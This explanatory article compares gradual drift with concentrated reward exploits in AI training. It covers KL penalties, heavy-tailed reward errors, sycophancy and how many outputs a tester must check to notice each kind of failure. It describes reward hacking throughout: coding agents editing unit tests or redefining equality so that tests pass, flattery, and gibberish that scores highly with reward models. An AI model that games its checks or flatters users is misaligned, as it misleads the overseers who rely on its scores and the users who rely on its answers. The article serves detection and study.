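# Is gradual drift in optimized AI systems safer than concentrated reward exploits?

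## What are diffuse drift and concentrated exploits?

Diffuse drift and concentrated exploits are two ways an AI system can go wrong when its developers train it to raise a score. Developers use a score because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good in a form that a training program could use, but the score is an imperfect substitute. In diffuse drift, training changes nearly all of the system's outputs a little. An assistant may grow slightly more flattering from one version to the next, for example. In a concentrated exploit, training produces a few outputs that score extremely well for bad reasons, such as a program that passes its test only because the AI that wrote it also edited the test. Researchers call both of these "reward hacking". It is not obvious which is safer, partly because people mean several different things by "safer".

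### How reward training works

Reward training begins with a language model that can already answer questions. This report calls it the base model and compares all later versions with it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses "base model" for an earlier stage and calls this one the reference model. The training program has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It repeats this with thousands of other prompts.

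The score is the proxy reward. The developers care about an answer's true value, which is how good it is by their own or their users' considered standards. Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write this as U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward, V is the true value and X is the reward error.

Proxy rewards mostly come from people's ratings or from a test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If one answer scores a point higher than the other, raters would pick it about 73% of the time. The reward model then has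 to score anything the assistant might write, after training on rather few comparisons. Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard.

A program can score answers to mathematics and coding problems. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against unit tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the outputs. The reward is typically 1 if the answer matches or every test passes, and 0 otherwise.

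Without some restraint, training pushes the model towards any text that scores high, including text unlike anything the raters ever saw. Most RLHF recipes therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The training program looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and π₀ is the base model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is an average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the price per nat. Kwa and colleagues describe the purpose as damage limitation: close to the base model, one hopes, the reward model's errors are still small.

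The best possible model under this objective gives each answer the base model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula.

According to Lambert, most RLHF still used a KL penalty as of 2026, but many recipes for reasoning models had dropped it because training runs had grown longer and a pass/fail reward seemed harder to over-optimize. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trust such rewards less, because the check covers only the end result and a lucky guess with an invented derivation can pass it.

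The general problem is called Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart's version was narrower and concerned statistical regularities that break down once someone uses them for control. Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. An over-optimized model scores better even on new examples. The fault is in the scoring, so more data scored the same way will not reveal it.

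### Two shapes of failure

Diffuse drift is a small change in many or most outputs that raises the proxy reward. A common example is an assistant that becomes slightly more agreeable in every answer, with warmer openings, softer corrections and a little more praise than a draft deserves. Agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant is usually called sycophancy.

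Shapira and colleagues trace how sycophancy gets in. Raters lean a little towards answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model inherits the lean, and training magnifies it. Under weak training pressure, the change in how often a model endorses a user's false belief is roughly

(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the rate at which the base model already agrees. With β = 1, p = 0.3 and a reward gap of 0.2, the rate goes from 30% to about 34%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks, so the drift gathers on questions where the base model wavers. In the team's experiments reward gaps were common, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration.

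Drift doesn't have to involve flattery. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" after training. Many of those answers were truthful, and a reader who saw only one of them would have found little wrong with it.

A concentrated exploit is a rare or narrow kind of output that earns a very high proxy reward without the matching true value. An everyday example is a coding agent (a language model that writes, edits and runs programs on its own) tampering with its test. Wang and colleagues describe a blunt version, in which the agent rewrites the test's assertions to "True". *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on terminology, describes a subtler one. The test compares the object the code returns with the object it should return, so the agent redefines what "equal"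 means for that object, and every comparison comes out true. The program may do nothing useful and still earn the maximum proxy reward. Its true value is then zero, or negative if someone relies on it.

Others classify these behaviours differently. The essay distinguishes training that reinforces behaviour developers did not want from a model cheating on a task, which it says can happen even when the training reward was correct. Wang and colleagues classify by whether the model exploits surface features such as length and politeness, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge, or the surrounding files and tools. Neither classification matches the distinction between diffuse and concentrated, which describes only how a change spreads over the outputs. For example, a model that adds "this response deserves a high score" to every answer is exploiting its judge through a diffuse change.

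### Versions A and B

In an invented example, an assistant gives one million answers a day. Its ordinary answers have proxy scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 10,000, or 100 a day, scores 100 for some bad reason. Further training produces one of two versions. Version A raises the score of every ordinary answer by 0.1. Version B leaves those scores unchanged and raises the share of 100-point answers to 11 in 10,000.

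| | Before | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of ordinary answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100-point answers per day | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Mean score of all answers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| KL divergence from before (nats) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |

The day's total rises by about 100,000 points in both versions, so a developer who watches only the average sees the same gain. In version A, almost every answer scores a tenth of a point higher. If the scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would prefer the new answer to the old one only 52.5 times in 100. In version B, the gain comes from a thousand additional answers at a hundred points each. By construction, those points are almost entirely reward error, but the example leaves open how version A's 0.1 points divide between error and true value.

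The KL figures use a bell curve for ordinary scores and measure differences only in the scores, not in the wording of the answers. Version B's penalty is about a third of Version A's, even though Version B is the more alarming change. This is because the penalty is an average, and even an elevenfold increase in something very rare hardly changes an average.

A score of 100 is more realistic for a learned reward model than for a unit test, which would cap the reward at 1. But on hard tasks that honest attempts rarely pass, a score of 1 stands out in much the same way because most other scores are 0.

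Whether such extreme scores occur depends on the tails of the score distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as human height, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* gives two examples of heavy tails from the writer Clay Shirky: the top 1% of a population owns 40% of the wealth, and the top 2% of Twitter users send 60% of the tweets.

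The difference also shows up when two values are drawn at random and their sum is huge. With light tails, both values tend to be fairly large, whereas with heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues note, a single extreme value most likely accounts for the sum. IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* summarizes this for the best-studied heavy-tailed class: "the sum behaves like the maximum." Kwa and colleagues proved that how well a KL penalty protects true value depends heavily on the tails of the reward error, and they found the two open reward models they examined consistent with light tails.

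Actual training probably falls somewhere between versions A and B. The exponential rule for the best model mixes the two. If β is set so that 100-point answers become eleven times as common, as in version B, it also raises ordinary answers by about 0.024, roughly a quarter of version A's drift. Shapira and colleagues find the same mixture in sycophancy. Because e^(r/β) rises steeply with r, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make a model more likely to agree even where corrections score better on average.

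### What "safer" can mean

Someone who calls one of these failures safer may be thinking of how much true value survives, meaning how good the answers are after training compared with the base model's. Or they may be thinking of how easily anyone would notice a change, which is a statistical question about how many answers a tester would have to check before version A, or version B, stood out from ordinary variation.

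A team can notice a change without recognizing that it is harmful. For example, it can measure precisely how much more often its assistant agrees with users and mistake this for better manners. Failures also differ in how easy they are to repair. Developers can lock a test file in an afternoon, but that does little good if the agent has other ways to cheat. Removing flattery from a reward model requires working out which of the raters' preferences put it there. The last measure is worst-case damage, the most harm that one output or a long run of outputs could do before the overseer steps in. The overseer is the people and automated checks that judge whether the system behaves as its developers intend. The same kind of failure is not necessarily safer on all five measures.

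The intuitive case for drift is that each answer changes very little. An assistant that is a tenth of a point more agreeable gives nearly the same answers as the one its developers tested, and no user gets a terrible one. Some of the gain may well be real, since people often find warmer answers more helpful. Some of the drift is also trivial. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* counts the overuse of a word like "genuinely" among the examples that are no cause for concern. A slow change also leaves developers time to react. Version B's thousand extra answers offer none of these reassurances, because a high-scoring answer can be arbitrarily bad, and one doctored test can let broken software reach customers.

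Concentrated exploits intuitively seem safer because they leave clear evidence. Once somebody opens the edited test file, there is little doubt that the agent cheated. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests that developers might easily catch very overt and persistent cheating during training and discard that version of the model. Drift is harder to spot because it is spread across all users and each answer looks acceptable on its own. In version A, the overseer could read a thousand answers without finding one to object to. A mild tendency to agree looks a lot like good service, at least until it becomes as strong as it was in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which Lambert cites as a case of extreme sycophancy.

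## Does a small change everywhere still bring real improvement?

Drift seems safer partly because some of the gain in score is probably real. Kwa and colleagues formalized this intuition. They modelled proxy reward U as the sum of true value V and reward error X, then asked what happens to V when training raises U. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, V rises too, and it keeps rising as the developer weakens the KL penalty. "Independent" here means that knowing how good an answer is gives no clue to how wrongly the reward model scores it. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for drift, but it relies on independence, which is its weakest assumption. If the errors favour worse answers, training can raise the score of every answer slightly while making every answer slightly worse.

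### What a gain costs

Training can raise an average score by moving every answer a little or by making a few extreme answers more common. A KL penalty favors whichever method adds less KL divergence for the same gain in average score, and that depends on the tails of the score distribution.

Version A moves a bell curve with standard deviation 1 to the right by 0.1. The KL divergence between two such curves a distance δ apart is δ²/2, so version A costs 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats per answer. In version B only the share of 100-point answers changes, from q = 0.0001 to p = 0.0011, which costs

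p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.0026 − 0.0010 = 0.0016 nats.

The positive term comes from the answers that became eleven times as common, and the negative term from all the others, which became slightly rarer.

Version B has such a small KL divergence only because the assistant was already giving 100 such answers a day. If its scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the probability of an answer 100 standard deviations above the mean would be about e^−5005. To gain 0.1 points on average, the model would have to give one such answer in every thousand, which would require a KL divergence of about 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 nats. Version A achieves the same gain with a thousandth of that divergence, the smallest possible for that gain. Multiplying this bell curve by e^(θu) and rescaling it moves the curve by θ, so with bell-curve scores, the best model under a KL penalty differs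 from the original only by an even drift.

The table below shows how many nats the same 0.1-point gain requires when all of it comes from answers that score about s. Each row assumes that high scores become rare at a different rate.

| Probability of a score above s | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.48 | 5.0 | 500 |
| e^−s | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.10 |
| 1/s³ | 0.016 | 0.0059 | 0.00015 |

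If scores follow a bell curve, favoring a few high-scoring answers takes more KL divergence as those answers get more extreme, so drift is more efficient. With an exponential tail, the borderline case, the divergence needed levels off at 0.1 nats. With the heavy tail in the bottom row, it falls towards zero, and a handful of answers scoring 10,000 needs about a thirtieth of the divergence that version A does.

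### The theorems

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes the bottom row. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M, however high, and any KL limit, however small, another distribution has a mean above M and stays within the limit. To build one, Kwa and colleagues choose a threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Values above t then add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · log(1/original probability of exceeding t). In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising t drives the divergence to zero while still adding at least about c to the mean.

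Theorem 2 applies to light-tailed distributions, where limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain approaches zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a model d nats from the base model can raise the mean by at most √(2d).

Another theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, and Corollary 1 combines these results for the case where true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. In that case, there are models arbitrarily close to the base model whose average proxy reward is arbitrarily high, while their average true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

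The corollary establishes that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty lets the reward and the divergence grow together, possibly with true value growing as well. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Their example is a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how extreme its cheating is. Once its average score is large, more extreme cheating increases its reward most. To stay within the fixed divergence, it can either cheat less often or lower the quality of its answers, and lowering quality loses far less reward.

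Theorem 4 gives conditions under which drift still brings real improvement. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and U varies continuously, then the true value of the best model grows without limit as β, the penalty per nat, goes to zero. The theorem's statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion requires it. The printed proof also appears to assume its conclusion in the last step. A direct argument works if both tails shrink faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's do. The best model multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The errors therefore inflate the score, but the model has exactly the true value it would have had if the developer had trained it on V itself.

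The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* works through the same ideas in a simpler setting than training, where answers are drawn at random and only those that score above a threshold are kept. With light tails, a high score usually contains a fair amount of both true value (V) and error (X), so average true value rises steadily with the threshold. If X has much heavier tails than V, average true value rises at first and then falls back to where it started, because nearly every answer that passes a very high threshold does so because of error.

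As long as V and X are independent, choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random. Heavy tails alone therefore lead to no gain in true value, but they don't push it below the base model's level.

Without independence, this floor no longer holds, and Theorem 2 is the remaining guarantee at small divergences. Theorem 2 also limits how far V can fall, provided that very bad answers are rare enough. If a single answer can do enormous harm, V has a heavy tail on the bad side. Applying Theorem 1 to −V then shows that a model's average true value can fall a great deal within a tiny KL budget.

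### Heavy tails in an experiment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed. They took scores from a small reward model and raised the size of each to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. This left the ranking of the answers unchanged and stretched only the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the new scores, and used a stronger reward model, not involved in the training, as a stand-in for true value.

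With a KL penalty and stretched scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stand-in for true value rose for a while and then collapsed. Since the ranking was the same throughout, the team could attribute the difference to the tails. The stand-in is itself a reward model with its own errors, so the collapse is good evidence that the two scores diverged but weaker evidence about what people would have thought of the answers.

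The same team tried replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which weights large changes in probability more heavily. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1),

and it approaches KL as α approaches 1. Versions A and B show what this does. At order 2 they cost almost the same, about 0.010 nats each. At order 4, version A costs 0.020 and version B costs 0.30. Raising the order reverses the discount that KL gives to a rare change. In the experiment, at orders from 2 to 10, the stand-in for true value typically rose and then levelled off, with no sharp collapse.

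Choosing the best of n answers by score offers similar protection without a penalty, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, however high its score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this method should avoid the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for the class of heavy-tailed rewards they study.

### How heavy are the tails of real rewards?

A reward model that takes texts of limited length as input can give only finitely many scores, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether they behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

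Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens for Starling to score. The small model's scores on random text were close to a bell curve, as were Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with heavier tails than a bell curve and one outlier that could indicate a truly heavy tail, though another test was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama text because nobody starts reward training from a model that writes random tokens. They caution that light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

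Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the study also used an automated search for text that Starling scores highly. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, and Llama had a probability of roughly e^−1340 of writing it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. With the same divergence, a model could give only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers and gain far more.

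Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But later work found much more extreme scores than Kwa and colleagues did in 2024. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for high-scoring nonsense. This nonsense averaged up to 43.78 points on a top-ranked reward model, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens.

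These results are compatible because reward models can work well on the text a base model normally writes and fail badly on text it would almost never write. A KL penalty heavily penalizes such text, as the 13 nats show, but many recipes for reasoning models have dropped it. Even with the penalty, the tail of the reward distribution can change during training. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model to exploit this kind of weakness under a KL penalty, its outputs' scores developed a heavier upper tail, while their scores from an outside reward model rose and then fell. Measuring the tail before training is therefore only partly reassuring.

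### When errors favour worse answers

Light tails are not enough to make drift beneficial, because the errors may also depend on true value. A simple rule gives the direction in which true value moves. Let θ stand for 1/β, so that the best model weights each answer's base probability by e^(θU) and θ grows as the penalty weakens. As θ increases, the average of V changes at the rate

dE[V]/dθ = E[VU] − E[V] · E[U] = Cov(V, U),

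with all averages taken over the answers of the model at that θ. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour. The proof writes the average as E₀[V e^(θU)] / E₀[e^(θU)], where E₀ is an average over the base model's answers, and differentiates the quotient. Putting U in place of V gives the rate at which the score itself changes, which is the variance of U. A variance is never negative, so the score goes up whatever happens to the answers. True value falls exactly when its covariance with the score is negative.

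Because U = V + X, this covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X). If the errors are independent of V, the second term is zero and drift helps. Drift does harm only if the errors favour worse answers strongly enough to outweigh the variance of V.

Suppose both V and X follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of −0.6 between V and X |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(V, X) | 0 | −1.2 |
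| Cov(V, U) | 1 | −0.2 |
| Standard deviation of U | 2.24 | 1.61 |
| Change in V when U rises by one standard deviation | +0.45 | −0.12 |

In both columns, the developer sees the score rise by one standard deviation, with a KL divergence of half a nat. A drift as small as version A's, a tenth of a standard deviation, would change true value by +0.045 in one case and −0.012 in the other. Drift becomes harmful here when the correlation between V and X falls below −0.5. In general, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of V divided by that of X, so the noisier the reward, the weaker the negative correlation needed to make drift harmful. If the errors vary no more than true value does, no correlation can make drift harmful.

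Such a correlation is likely in rewards based on people's approval. The errors would be independent of true value only if raters overrated good and bad answers equally often and by equal amounts. But when a user is wrong, an answer that accepts the mistake loses true value and may gain approval for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement supportive or polite even when they don't share the user's belief. Raters who do share it may think the agreeing answer is correct. The team conjectures that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

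Even when most raters favour agreement, correction can earn a higher average reward. A well-fitted Bradley–Terry reward model reflects the average log-odds of winning a comparison, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 70% of the time in 90% of comparisons. In the other 10%, where the user's claim is absurd, they win only once in 10,000. Agreement then wins 63% of comparisons overall but has a lower average reward than correction.

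Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Some of that gap may come from style, since the team used different instructions for the two sets of answers. Larger commercial reward models may also do better.

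The measured gap predicted behaviour. When the team used a reward model to pick the best of N answers from a different language model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could therefore see truthfulness improve and miss that it was getting worse on a large minority of questions.

### From improvement to decline

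The covariance in the rule depends on the current model, so it can change during training. An example from Shapira and colleagues, with the roles reversed, illustrates this. Suppose the base model corrects a mistaken user half the time, and every correction scores 1. The other half of its answers agree with the user. Of these, 99% score 0, but 1% happen to use a phrasing that the reward model overrates, and score 10.

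Corrections score 1 on average and agreement scores 0.1, so training first lowers the rate of agreement, from 50% to about 46% at θ = 0.24. A developer who tested the model this early would find it more honest than the base model. The covariance then changes sign because e^(10θ) grows much faster than e^θ, and the rare 10-point answers begin to dominate. The rate is back at 50% by θ = 0.39 and reaches 99% by θ = 1, when almost all answers use the overrated phrasing.

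Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also undermine the result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for mediocre ones, with V between −1 and 1, it contains an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At first, a higher score indicates a better answer. But at very high thresholds, nearly all the surviving answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so average true value approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, the starting average. It works out at 1, because the best mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but either limit rules out the unlimited growth in Theorem 4.

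In a comment published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reviewer explains why a reward might be reliable at first and misleading later. People choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary situations, but optimization can lead away from those situations. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. The reviewer doubts that such errors behave anything like independent noise.

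Researchers had seen improvement turn into decline before most of this theory existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton named the phenomenon in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao's team found that a model trained on an imperfect reward starts to do worse by the true standard if the KL divergence grows too large.

This finding is in tension with Theorem 4, under which true value should never start to fall if reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors do depend on true value, so a model trained towards high error picks up features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and his co-authors did their work, may have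 had heavier tails than the open ones.

Later work gives some support to more than one of these explanations. The gibberish results show that a better search finds far more extreme scores. The stretched-score experiment shows that heavy tails can make true value rise and then fall under a KL penalty, and the agreement measurements show that a reward can favour worse answers even without extreme scores. How far true value falls helps distinguish the explanations. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value can bring a model back down to the base model's level, but a fall below that level requires errors that depend on true value.

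In the bell-curve examples, reward training moves the pair of curves without changing their covariance, so true value moves in a straight line, up or down, and cannot rise and then fall. In real training, a developer who measures the covariance on the base model's answers learns only which way true value will move at first. To find out whether the direction has changed, they would have to judge the true value of new answers from each version, and for a drift of version A's size, the difference could be a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

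## How many outputs must be checked to notice each kind of change?

A tester who scores about 1,080 random answers can usually tell that version A differs from the assistant before training. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit in version B, the tester must read about 2,720 random answers, but sorting the day's answers by proxy score will put exploits at the top of the list. These figures assume the tester knows what to measure and can measure it without error, which is often harder than checking enough answers.

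### Reading answers at random

In version A, ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.1 instead of 0 and the same standard deviation, 1. Suppose a tester draws one answer from version A and one from the earlier assistant, reads both scores perfectly, and guesses that the higher score belongs to version A. The gap between the two scores has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √2, so the guess is right with probability

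Φ(0.1/√2) = 0.528,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. That is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Averaging helps because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, while the shift stays at 0.1. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching the change, the tester needs

n = ((1.645 + 1.645)/0.1)² ≈ 1,080 answers.

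Each 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the mean that cuts off the last 5% of a bell curve. One limits the rate of false alarms to 5%, and the other does the same for misses. The formula divides by the square of the shift, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many answers.

The formula treats the old average as known. A tester who has to estimate it from an equal number of old answers needs about 2,160 answers from each version. Giving both versions the same prompts requires fewer answers, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. If the two scores for a prompt have a correlation of 0.8, about 430 pairs are enough. If the tester has only raters' choices between old and new answers, and raters prefer the new answer 52.5% of the time, the tester needs about 4,300 comparisons.

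The tester should also keep the 100-point answers out of the average. The assistant was already giving one in every 10,000 answers, so a sample of 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance of containing one, which would raise the sample's average by 0.1, as much as version A's entire drift. Capping scores at, say, 5 and counting the higher ones separately keeps the tester from mistaking such an answer for drift.

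For version B the tester has to look for individual exploits. If a share p of answers are exploits, n random answers contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If 11 in 10,000 answers contain an exploit, n is about 2,720. If one in a million does, n is about 3 million, which is everything the assistant writes in three days. A tester who recognizes only half of the exploits they read needs to check twice as many answers.

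A sample of 2,720 answers from the earlier assistant would contain at least one exploit about 24% of the time, so finding one doesn't show that anything has changed. To show that the rate has risen, with the same 5% limit on false alarms and 95% chance of detection, the tester needs to read about 5,700 answers and raise the alarm if at least three contain exploits. Noticing version B by random reading therefore takes about five times as many answers as noticing version A. But a single exploit is worth investigating even if the rate hasn't changed, whereas no single answer from version A would be a reason to investigate.

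### Sorting by score

A reward model can score every answer in a day's log, so developers can read the highest-scoring answers first instead of sampling at random. The highest score among a million ordinary answers is typically just under 5. Version B's 1,100 exploits all score 100, so developers can find one by reading only the top answer. The number of scores above 50 also rises from 100 to 1,100 in a day.

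Sorting by score doesn't reveal the change in version A. The same 100 old exploits are still at the top, followed by the best ordinary answers, which now reach about 5.0 instead of 4.9. Averaging the whole log does reveal it, because the average of a million capped scores has a standard error of only 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 shift. But the developer trained the assistant to score higher, so the increase looks like success.

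Sorting is also less useful when the reward has a ceiling. Suppose a coding agent attempts 10,000 tasks, passes 3,000 honestly and passes 10 more by tampering with the tests. All 3,010 earn the maximum reward of 1, so sorting can't separate them. A tester would have to read about 780 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding a case of tampering, compared with about 2,600 if they sampled from all 10,000.

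### When exploits score like good answers

The same difficulty can arise with learned reward models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. They also trained a small classifier, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The Hacker received more reward for exploits that the Auditor missed, so each had to keep improving against the other.

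The team then looked at outputs with a proxy reward above 0.85.

| Task | Genuine | Exploits | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Padding answers to make them longer | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Gaming code tests | 2 | 303 | 99% |

Genuine answers and exploits overlapped in score, so no cutoff could have fully separated them. This seriously limits filtering by reward. The overlap matters less to a tester choosing what to read, since almost any high-scoring coding answer in this experiment would have been an exploit. Sorting by score would help much less with an assistant whose high-scoring answers are mostly good.

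The activations distinguished exploits from genuine answers better than the score did. The average proxy reward was 0.91 for 500 genuine answers and 0.89 for 500 exploits, all chosen for high scores. GPT-4, judging from the text, gave the two groups average ratings of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. In the code task, the Auditor misjudged 5–6% of both genuine answers and exploits. If it did as well on version B, it would flag about 57,000 of the day's million answers, and about one in 55 of those would be an exploit. The tester would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit after reading about 160 flagged answers, instead of 2,720 random ones.

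That estimate is probably optimistic. Beigi and colleagues also report that, when given pairs of one exploit and one genuine answer in the code task, the Auditor ranked about 84% of the pairs correctly. With error rates of 5–6%, it would have ranked at least 89% correctly on the same answers, so the two results must come from different test sets. The Auditor also did much worse on unfamiliar exploits. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other tasks, or the reverse, it ranked only 55–62% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

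The experiment also suggests that sycophancy and longer answers are not entirely diffuse. As training went on, a growing share of outputs earned high reward but agreed poorly with the raters' preferences. That share reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code gaming. The team describes exploitation as a "drifting subpopulation rather than a uniform policy shift."

A developer can't tell from an average whether all outputs changed a little or some changed a lot. On one of the team's models, ordinary reward training raised the average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens. Every answer might have grown by about 200 tokens, or 40% might have grown by about 500 while the rest stayed the same. The median would rise by about 200 tokens in the first case and usually by much less in the second, so a developer can tell them apart by comparing the whole distribution of lengths.

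The percentages alone don't prove that there was a subgroup, because moving an entire bell curve up by one standard deviation can raise the share above a fixed line from 5% to 26%. The better evidence is that genuine answers and exploits with similar scores separated clearly when the team measured how well each answer's activations matched the difference between preferred and rejected answers.

### Many small shifts or a few large ones

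Statisticians have studied the choice between averaging and looking for extremes more generally. Suppose a tester has a million scores that would follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if nothing had changed, but some may have shifted upwards by the same amount. The table shows how large the shift must be for a 95% chance of noticing it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Answers that shift, out of a million | Shift needed if the tester uses the average | Shift needed if the tester uses the highest score |
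|---|---|---|
| All | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 33 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 330 | 4.7 |

The sum of a million scores has a standard deviation of √1,000,000 = 1,000, so the shifts must add up to a few thousand points before they show in the average. A change shows in the highest score when at least one shifted answer scores above about 5.3, a level that the highest of a million ordinary scores reaches only 5% of the time. The highest score is the much better test when ten answers shift, but the average overtakes it at around 1,000 shifted answers, the square root of a million, and is much better when all of them shift.

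*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) defines a signal as dense if it affects more than about √n of n measurements and sparse if it affects fewer. The measurements are counts, such as the number of particles arriving in each interval, and large counts behave much like bell-curve data. A chi-squared test, which adds up the squared deviations, reaches the theoretical limit for detecting dense signals but loses its power for sparse ones of modest size. A test of the largest deviation reaches the limit only when the signal is very sparse, affecting fewer than about the fourth root of n measurements, or about 32 out of a million.

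For intermediate changes, the best evidence may be in neither the average nor the maximum. Suppose 1,000 answers in a million shift by 1.9 points. Checking the average detects this about 60% of the time, and checking the maximum about 30%. Counting the answers above 3 points detects it about 97% of the time, because the count is normally about 1,350, with a standard deviation of 37, and the shift adds about 134.

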